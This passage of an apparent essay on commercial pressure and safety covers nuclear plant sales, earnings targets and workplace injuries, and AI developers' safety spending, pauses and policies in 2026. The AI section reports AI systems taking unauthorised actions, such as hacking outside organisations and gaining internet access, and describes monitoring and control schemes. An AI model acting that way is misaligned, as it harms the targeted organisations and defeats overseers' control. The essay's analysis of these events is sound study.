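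Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety had improved at the plants that were sold. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at those plants with the change at plants that were not sold. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because American reactors were becoming safer anyway. By 2007 the whole fleet of about 104 reactors needed its emergency safety systems about 25 times a year, far less often than in the mid-1980s.

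Suppose the sold plants averaged 1.2 emergency shutdowns a year before the sales and 0.6 afterwards, while the others went from 1.1 to 0.8. The sold plants improved by 0.6 and the others by 0.3. The method assumes that the sold plants would have improved by 0.3 anyway and attributes the remaining 0.3 to the sales.

This comparison works only if the sold and unsold plants would have improved equally without the sales. The troubled plants that raised their maintenance spending in the 1980s show how this assumption could fail. If utilities had been keener to sell plants that were recovering from a bad period, a recovery already under way would look like an effect of the sale. Hausman allowed for differences in technology and size, but a sale can bring more experienced operators as well as a new way of earning money, and the comparison cannot easily separate their effects.

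Hausman found that the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation doses for workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of these estimates were uncertain because such events are rare. The improvement is more striking because the plants were also running more, which should have created more opportunities for something to go wrong. Other economists had found that their output rose by 10 percentage points.

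Hausman suggests that merchant owners improved management and maintenance because they lost more than regulated utilities when a plant stopped, and that these improvements made the plants both more productive and safer. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so nearly every hour of operation is profitable. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown costs $960,000 a day in lost sales, or almost $29m over thirty days. The owner also has to pay for repairs while still paying the staff. A regulated utility could expect its prices to cover much of its costs, so it had less to gain from avoiding a shutdown.

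If Hausman is right, the pursuit of profit made managers more careful because their care affected results within the year. Northeast Utilities, which owned Millstone, was a regulated utility, and the merchant plants in Hausman's study outperformed plants owned by utilities of that kind.

### A dispute about the data

Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected several problems they found in the data and methods, the effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, they found no significant effect. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal.

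A real improvement in management should not depend so heavily on two years. Leaving out years makes any effect harder to detect, which may explain part of the change. Lei and Tsai's criticism was also about initiating events, while Hausman had found reductions in fires, enforcement actions and radiation doses too. But those results were already uncertain, and initiating events are one of the main measures of how safely a reactor runs. It seems wiser not to rely on the claim that the sales made plants safer.

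The weaker claim, that the sales did not make the plants noticeably more dangerous, still holds after the correction. Lei and Tsai found a smaller improvement or no clear effect, and did not report that safety had deteriorated. This is evidence against the view that more exposure to the market must lead to neglect. It is weaker evidence against the view that neglect builds up slowly, because the typical sale took place in 2001 and the new owners had been running the plants for little more than a decade when Hausman published her results.

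### Why shutdowns are a poor guide to meltdowns

Nobody can measure directly whether the sales changed the risk of a meltdown. Suppose the chance of one was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the new owners' neglect made it ten times as high. Fifty reactors operating for a decade would still have a 61% chance of no meltdown at all. Hausman acknowledges that she assumes the more common events she counted rise and fall with the risk of disaster.

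Emergency shutdowns, or scrams, are an imperfect measure of danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that a reactor is designed to shut itself down if a problem is detected, so a scram means both that something went wrong and that the protection worked. A plant with many scrams probably has unreliable equipment, but one with very few could still have a serious fault, such as the closed valves at Three Mile Island, in a system it rarely uses.

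The prospect of losing revenue may encourage better maintenance, but it could also discourage cautious shutdowns. Suppose operators notice a small leak and are not sure whether it is dangerous. Stopping to check costs almost $1m a day, and probably nothing will happen if they carry on. A plant where operators always carried on might lose very little output until it had an accident. There is no evidence here that merchant owners did this, but a count of shutdowns would be a poor way to detect it.

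Airline incident counts have a different weakness, since they depend on someone reporting the incidents. In Rose's data, international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic ones, although they had about 35% more accidents. The American authorities probably heard less about what happened abroad. Rose also thought that careful airlines might report a larger share of their incidents. This could be why the largest airlines reported more incidents in their most profitable years.

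Accidents that cause deaths or serious damage are much harder to hide than less serious events, so the evidence that finances affect airline safety is better than the evidence that ownership has any effect on nuclear safety. Even so, most of the accidents Rose counted killed nobody.

### When profit and prevention align

Hausman names several conditions that her explanation depends on, one of which is that the regulator can shut down an unsafe plant. A failed emergency generator does not reduce the electricity a reactor sells, but an order to stop until the generator is repaired does. The threat of such an order was not enough at Millstone, though.

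Owners also have less reason to maintain a plant that has no profitable future. An owner who plans to close a reactor in two years may skip repairs that would take five years to pay for themselves, much as a manager who is about to leave might. Because the law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, the prospect of losing electricity sales gives owners a reason to prevent breakdowns but not enough reason to prevent the worst accidents. Hausman therefore regards strict safety regulation as necessary even for profitable plants.

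Breakdowns were also expensive at Texas City, but BP kept cutting the refinery's budget, and the federal workplace safety agency posed no comparable threat to the refinery's output. The penalties the agency collected there in the twenty years before the explosion roughly equalled what the reactor in the example would lose in two hours.

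## Statistical studies of earnings pressure and worker injuries

Listed American companies report their earnings every three months, and investors compare them with stock analysts' forecasts. Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their financial targets. Researchers can test a similar idea on many more workplaces in other industries, because factories and warehouses keep injury records for the government. Researchers can also ask the executives who produce the earnings figures what they do when they are likely to miss a target.

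### What finance executives say they would cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed about 400 executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. They asked what each executive's company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even at a small loss of value. Only 8% said it might alter an accounting assumption. One executive pointed out that auditors can query a company's accounts but can't easily object to an ordinary business decision.

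Another question described a project that would earn 16% a year at a company with a 12% cost of capital, so the project was worth doing. But it would reduce that quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts were forecasting $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
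| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Acceptance drops most where the project would make the company miss the forecast, which fits the idea that managers make sacrifices to reach a target. The last row doesn't fit, because a company heading for $1.40 will miss the forecast anyway and its managers have nothing to gain by rejecting the project. Graham and colleagues were surprised that more of these managers didn't accept it.

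Only 40% of the executives agreed that meeting earnings targets helped employees earn bonuses, while 82% said it supported the share price and 77% mentioned managers' reputation outside the company. Several explained that their bonuses depended on internal targets, which were higher than the analysts' forecasts. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own pay, but if these answers are honest, abolishing bonuses could leave most of the pressure to meet earnings targets in place.

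The executives also described something close to Stein's model. They thought investors expected any well-run company to find an extra cent or two when it needed to, and would suspect hidden problems in one that didn't. 78% said they would give up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Most thought this was the right choice, because a fall in the share price would also do damage.

Only about 10% of the executives approached took part in the survey, and the questions were hypothetical. The survey also grouped maintenance with research and advertising, so the 80% who said they would cut such spending could include executives who would cut advertising but never safety maintenance. However, some of those interviewed mentioned deferring maintenance.

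### Injuries at companies that just beat the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the effects of cuts in safety spending in injury records. They matched reports from individual workplaces to the earnings of the companies that owned them, producing 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 American firms between 2002 and 2011. They then compared companies that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with those that missed them or beat them by more.

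Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just met analysts' earnings forecasts than at other companies, after adjusting for other differences. Before adjustment, the median workplace had 4.24 cases a year per 100 employees at these companies and 3.69 at the rest, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

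The most revealing comparison is between companies that narrowly meet or beat analysts' forecasts and those that narrowly miss. Suppose analysts expect two companies to earn $1.00 a share, and one reports $1.01 and the other $0.99. Their businesses have done about equally well, so there is no obvious reason for their workers to get hurt at different rates. But suppose the first company was heading for $0.98, and its managers added three cents a share, or $6m on 200 million shares, by increasing overtime and postponing training. If many companies do this, those just above the forecast will be more likely to have done it than those just below.

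Some other explanations fit the pattern badly. A shortage of money explains it no better than it explained Madsen's results. If busy factories caused the injuries, companies that beat the forecast easily should have the most injuries. Injuries also cost money, so they should push a company below the forecast rather than above it.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that companies which often land just above the forecast differ from others in ways that the adjustments miss. They may, for example, manage analysts more carefully. Among the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed, 81% gave analysts some guidance about future earnings, and a company can beat a forecast by talking it down. Some of the companies that just missed had presumably put pressure on their workers too. And because the injury figures cover whole years, they can't show whether people got hurt in the last hectic weeks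 before the results.

Caskey and Ozel found signs that earnings pressure leads to injuries through heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Both measures are crude. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a broad category of overheads that includes much else. A 10% rise in output per employee, their measure of workload, was associated with only about 1% more injuries at companies that narrowly met the forecast, relative to the others. That seems too weak to explain much of the difference in injuries between the two groups, although a few weeks of overtime would barely show in a year's output.

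The gap was smaller in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more, and among firms that depended on government contracts, which they could lose through a poor safety record. In each of these settings, companies face more pressure to pay attention to injuries or higher costs when they happen.

This could mean that managers weigh the cost of injuries and stop risking them when they become more expensive. But *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, preferred the explanation that managers and workers lose sight of safety when they are concentrating on a target. Ozel sounded less sure in a university press release by Magelssen, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017). He said that managers have to decide what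 is best for investors and that "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries". The data fit both explanations, and Vaughan and Perrow had the same difficulty with *Challenger*.

### Analysts who watch as well as forecast

Using the same government data, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that injury rates were 16% lower at companies with many analysts (the 75th percentile) than at those with few (the 25th). This is the opposite of what might be expected if analysts' forecasts put workers at risk. They suggest that analysts monitor managers and deter them from running dangerous workplaces, because accidents cost shareholders money.

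Companies followed by many analysts may simply be better run, so Bradley and colleagues also studied companies that lost analysts because brokerages closed or merged, which had nothing to do with safety. Injury rates at those companies' workplaces rose by 33% relative to similar workplaces. The increase supports their theory, but its size is hard to believe. Losing one brokerage's analyst should usually matter less than moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage, yet the estimated effect is twice as large.

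Bradley and colleagues' result doesn't refute Caskey and Ozel's. They controlled for whether a company had just met its forecast and still found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Analysts' attention could make a company safer in most years, even if the company cut corners on safety in years when it was just short of its forecast.

The analysts may have been watching recordable injury rates, the kind of figure that misled BP. Bradley and colleagues quote a 2017 Morgan Stanley report that praised a manufacturer for cutting its rate from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees. They also found that companies with more analysts were more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay, so some of the difference in injuries between companies with more and fewer analysts could be under-reporting.

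Other evidence on whether investors' attention reduces or increases injuries is mixed. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted, which supports the monitoring theory. But UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study that found injury rates 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who profit when the share price falls and probably watch a company as closely as anyone does.

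### Joining and leaving the stock market

A more direct test is to compare companies listed on the stock market with private ones. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The raw averages were 8.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers at listed companies and 9.1 at private ones. They attribute the difference to closer attention from journalists and regulators. They also report that when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies, which had lost more scrutiny.

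Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found the opposite in coal mining, where safety deteriorated when listed companies took ownership of mines. This happened mainly at the mines where productivity rose most, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. The finding resembles Perrow's point about elites who live close enough to the danger to be hurt by it. An owner who knows the miners' families may accept lower output than a distant company would. Mines are also more like refineries than most workplaces in the other studies are, so this result probably deserves more weight here than a single-industry finding usually would.

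Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied 244 listed companies that private-equity firms bought and took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Such firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and sell them some years later. After the buyouts, injury rates fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer injuries.

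Relief from quarterly earnings pressure is one possible reason injuries fell after companies were taken private. The fall was larger at companies that previously had many analysts and fast-trading shareholders, where short-term pressure should have been strongest. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) presented this as evidence that the end of market pressure had made the workplaces safer. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, since these companies may also have differed from the others in other ways. Executives they interviewed talked more about new owners who collected better information and monitored every level of the business.

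The new owners were not especially patient either. They made the most money when they relisted a company on the stock market, and companies whose injury rates had fallen further were more likely to be relisted. An owner who plans to sell in five years can benefit from preventing sprained backs, because the savings come quickly, but has little more reason than the departing refinery manager to prevent an explosion that may be twenty years away.

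### Short of cash, or too busy

Some of these injuries may result from a shortage of cash rather than from managers' focus on the short term. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries rose after companies took on more debt. A typical increase in debt relative to assets was followed by injury rates about 6% above the average the next year. They then examined three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. Other differences between companies could explain any one of these results, but are unlikely to explain all three.

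Some companies do not pay for training because they cannot borrow the money, while others could pay but prefer better quarterly results. These two problems are not always easy to separate. When a company breaches the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more control over it, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous. These companies are short of money, but they are also under pressure from lenders who want to be repaid soon.

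Data from American metal mines make it possible to separate the effects of production pressure and a shortage of money more clearly. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but it also loses more revenue for each hour it spends on precautions instead of production. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. Yet when a mine received extra cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. So a shortage of money does harm safety, but in these mines the production pressure from higher prices outweighed the benefit of having more cash.

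### Executives' shares, options and legal duties

Few of these studies measure how executives' own rewards affect their decisions, which is the main subject of the short-termism argument. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, gives two reasons why this is hard to study. Boards choose executives' contracts to suit the company, so a company with short-term contracts may have invested less anyway. And even if a contract causes executives to cut investment, the cut may have been sensible.

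Edmans and two colleagues dealt with the first problem by looking at when executives' shares vest, which is when executives become free to sell them. Boards usually set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. Growth in spending on research and equipment slowed in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. This is good evidence that an executive's personal time horizon affects what the company spends. The study covered investment in general, but researchers could repeat it with maintenance budgets or overdue inspections.

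*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) examines an outcome closer to safety, violations of workplace law. It covers 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018 and measures how much a chief executive's wealth would grow if the share price became more volatile. Stock options reward volatility because their holder gains from a large rise in the share price but can lose no more than the options' value in a large fall. A typical increase in this incentive was associated with 6.7% more violations. Violations fell after a change in accounting rules made options less attractive to companies.

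An option therefore has a minimum payoff, like the refinery manager's bonus. But this gives managers an incentive to take risks, which isn't the same as an incentive to favour short-term results. The violations also included breaches of labour law as well as safety rules.

Personal liability for executives seems to reduce injuries. In January 2009 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that executives who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same legal duties as directors. The ruling did not change executives' bonuses. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) found that injury rates then fell by 8% to 11% at companies incorporated in Delaware, compared with similar companies elsewhere. The effect was weaker at companies that were short of money, where executives may have wanted to spend more on safety but could not.

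### Does the stock market make companies short-sighted?

Economists and lawyers still disagree about whether stock markets cause short-termism. The legal scholar Mark Roe and the economist Steven Kaplan are among the sceptics. A good general reason for doubt is that if listed companies had been giving up worthwhile investments for decades, their profits should have suffered by now, and investors could have made easy money by buying them and restoring the spending.

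Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth about 6% less, which is some evidence that companies pass up worthwhile safety spending. If the injuries caused the loss of value, shareholders would have gained from more prevention, and investors in the buyouts might have collected that gain. But badly managed companies probably have both more injuries and lower share prices, which could also explain the correlation.

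The sceptics' argument is much weaker for major accidents. If a hundred refineries dropped the prevention programme in the earlier example, their combined profits would rise by $1bn a year, and in an average two-year period only one of them would explode. Its owners would suffer badly, but the other 99 would look more efficient. An investor who bought one of them and restored the programme would report lower profits for as long as anyone was likely to track the results. Decades of healthy profits across the stock market are therefore weak evidence of whether companies are neglecting the prevention of very rare disasters.

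### Sprains and explosions

Most of the injuries in these studies are sprains, bruises, cuts and fractures, and the main causes are falls, overexertion and contact with objects. Several of the studies use a government survey that left out employers whose safety other federal agencies regulate, such as mines. Caskey and Ozel also dropped utilities, which ran many of the country's nuclear plants.

A larger sample would not solve the problem. Suppose all 35,350 of Caskey and Ozel's yearly records came from refineries with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and a quarter of the records were from years with earnings pressure. If pressure raised the risk by 12%, there would be about ten accidents in the pressured group instead of nine, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

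UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study that found toxic releases were 15% higher when American companies were close to analysts' forecasts. Such releases might be a better measure of process safety than injuries are, but a plant can also release more by increasing production or spending less on filters, without an explosion becoming more likely.

The two routes to injury Caskey and Ozel describe also take different lengths of time. A tired worker can fall off a ladder the same afternoon, while a pipe that nobody inspects may hold for another ten years. If pressure leads a company to cut both rest breaks and inspections, a rise in injuries could be an early sign of wider neglect. But a study of this kind, which measures safety by counting injuries, would have classed the Texas City refinery as getting safer.

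## What AI developers spend on safety and how they decide under commercial pressure

Companies that develop advanced AI do not publish anything like an injury rate. Evidence about how they treat safety comes mostly from their announcements, their statements to investors and the accounts of departing employees. The two best-documented companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both warn that AI could do enormous harm if people misused it or lost control of it, and both compete to release better models every few months.

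Their safety work includes training models to behave as people intend (alignment), monitoring what the models do, blocking misuse and preventing theft of the models. Both companies have already had the equivalent of near misses at a refinery. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

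### What the computing figures count

AI research takes huge amounts of computing power, so how a developer divides it is one measure of its priorities. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

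The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caution that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. A researcher might spend a month working out how to tell whether a model is lying and use almost no computing, while a single training run occupies thousands of chips. But Anthropic chose the week and classified the work itself, and one week cannot show a trend. The figure may also be out of date, because the company has since disclosed Claude's hacks and moved more staff to safety.

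The 6% is hard to convert into dollars. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving customers. If half of it went on research, 6% of that half would be about $300m for the quarter. There is no agreed figure for how much would be enough, and even a large sum may not be. Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries and was still deteriorating.

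An older promise by OpenAI shows why the wording of such figures matters. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and it set up a "superalignment" team to lead the work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the promised amount would soon have been a small share of the company's computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year, by You's estimate. If its computing power grew as fast, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

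*OpenAI 2024-2025*, on the personal site digidai (2026), describes a later team as the successor to superalignment. OpenAI disbanded that team after sixteen months, and its leader became "chief futurist". A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, but outsiders then have a harder time telling how much of the work survives.

OpenAI's more recent spending on monitoring adds to the cost of running its models. In August 2026 OpenAI described detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security limit, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a 20% compute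 cost for this system. Because that figure is not a share of research, it does not mean that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Monitoring may also be harder to cut than research, because switching off a detector has an immediate effect, unlike cancelling most research projects.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a scheme that could make such figures comparable. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it and on which chips, and classify it by common rules. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, and in their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, the scheme could detect a fall that large, but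 the error would be as big as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81bn in the largest offering on record. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks. Anthropic said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

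The website The State of AI points out that warning about AI had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That makes the warning there more serious than one in a speech. However, a company is more likely to get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk than for including one, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is.

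In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company said it had to divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety, but did not say how much went to safety. It also said that its revenue depended on new models, and that staying at the frontier involved a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. These statements are close to Reason's point that the returns on production are more certain than the returns on protection. However, Anthropic also said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI.

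Anthropic had raised $141bn by the end of June and still had about $131bn of it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it had agreed to pay around $450bn for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and could not cancel most of the contracts. Spread evenly, that is $45bn to $64bn a year. Its revenue was $35bn in the year to September but was growing fast, with $16.8bn coming in the last quarter. The company can easily afford more safety research this year, but would find it much harder to afford a long period of losing customers to a rival's better model.

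Investors cannot vote the founders out after a bad quarter, because the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, though thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Unlike the refinery manager who leaves after three years, the founders can also expect to be in charge when any neglect of safety has consequences.

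But voting control doesn't reduce competitive pressure. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal business.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. By the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead while safety concerns were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If OpenAI stays private, researchers could compare it with Anthropic, but two companies are too few to isolate the effect of being listed.

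### Promises that gave way

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The policy is a set of voluntary rules that require stronger protections for more capable models. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to CNN (2026).

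This is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a safety rule, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Kaplan's argument is not quite short-termism, since it is about what would be safest for the world and could be right even if the company had no interest in this year's revenue. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a company that simply wanted to keep selling would make it too.

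One test of the argument's sincerity is whether Anthropic supports rules that would also bind its rivals. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law under which regulators could block the training or release of dangerous models. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was weaker. Under the draft, the government could have stopped a model only by asking a judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, compares the two proposals and treats the leaked one as more reliable evidence of Anthropic's position.

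Anthropic had changed its policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of protection before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, its policy still lacked some of the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. The company replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define the level of capability at which a model would need fourth-level protections. As with NASA's launch waivers, the company had followed a written procedure, which does not settle whether the change was wise.

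### Resignations and dismissals

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. His account sounds more like production pressure than managers deliberately weighing lives against money.

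Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. BP's managers may never have noticed the danger at Texas City, but it is implausible that Anthropic's managers are unaware of the danger of AI. They could still know that the technology is dangerous in general without thinking that the next model is. Similarly, most of the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch did not expect to lose the shuttle.

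Safety researchers had already been leaving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for such AI, left in October 2024, saying his research would have more impact outside. People who leave in protest are more likely to talk to journalists than people who are content, so these accounts can show what the disagreements are about but not how many employees share those concerns.

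OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

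Outsiders have not seen the investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. The effect of the dismissals on other staff may matter more than who was right. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. On the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied, sailors who wrongly stopped flights faced no penalty.

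### Pauses and withheld models

Both companies also held back work in 2026 that they could have sold or used:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| Anthropic | Riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Claude's unauthorised actions |
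| OpenAI | Some training of unreleased models | Two weeks in August | Signs of misalignment |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks from November | A higher standard of safety |

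Some of these pauses were narrower than they sound. Anthropic's summer pause applied to certain kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", but that the company still expected to release new models soon. The Next Web reports that the pause affected only models planned for after those releases.

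OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done poorly in safety evaluations. This is better evidence of restraint, since the model was finished and OpenAI could have sold it. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos for four months. Amodei said the delay had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost.

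At least two of these pauses came after a model had done something it should not have. As with the nuclear plants on the regulator's watch list, extra caution after trouble does not mean a company was careful enough before. A developer whose models break into other organisations also faces lawsuits and angry governments, so it might stop to fix the problem even if it cared only about money.

### The six-week delay

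Anthropic's latest delay looks different because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but a larger share of those who can build models.

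Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the six-week delay would be extended if safety progress by January was not good enough. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei said this pause had caused "costly delays".

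Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the delay affected a model that customers could not have bought for months anyway, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

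Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Much of the rise may have had nothing to do with the chief executive's essay, because funds that track MSCI's global share indexes had to buy the stock that day. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any visible sacrifice for safety. Stein's model does not predict that they would, because it concerns spending they cannot see, and so a quiet reduction in safety testing is a bigger worry than a publicly announced delay.

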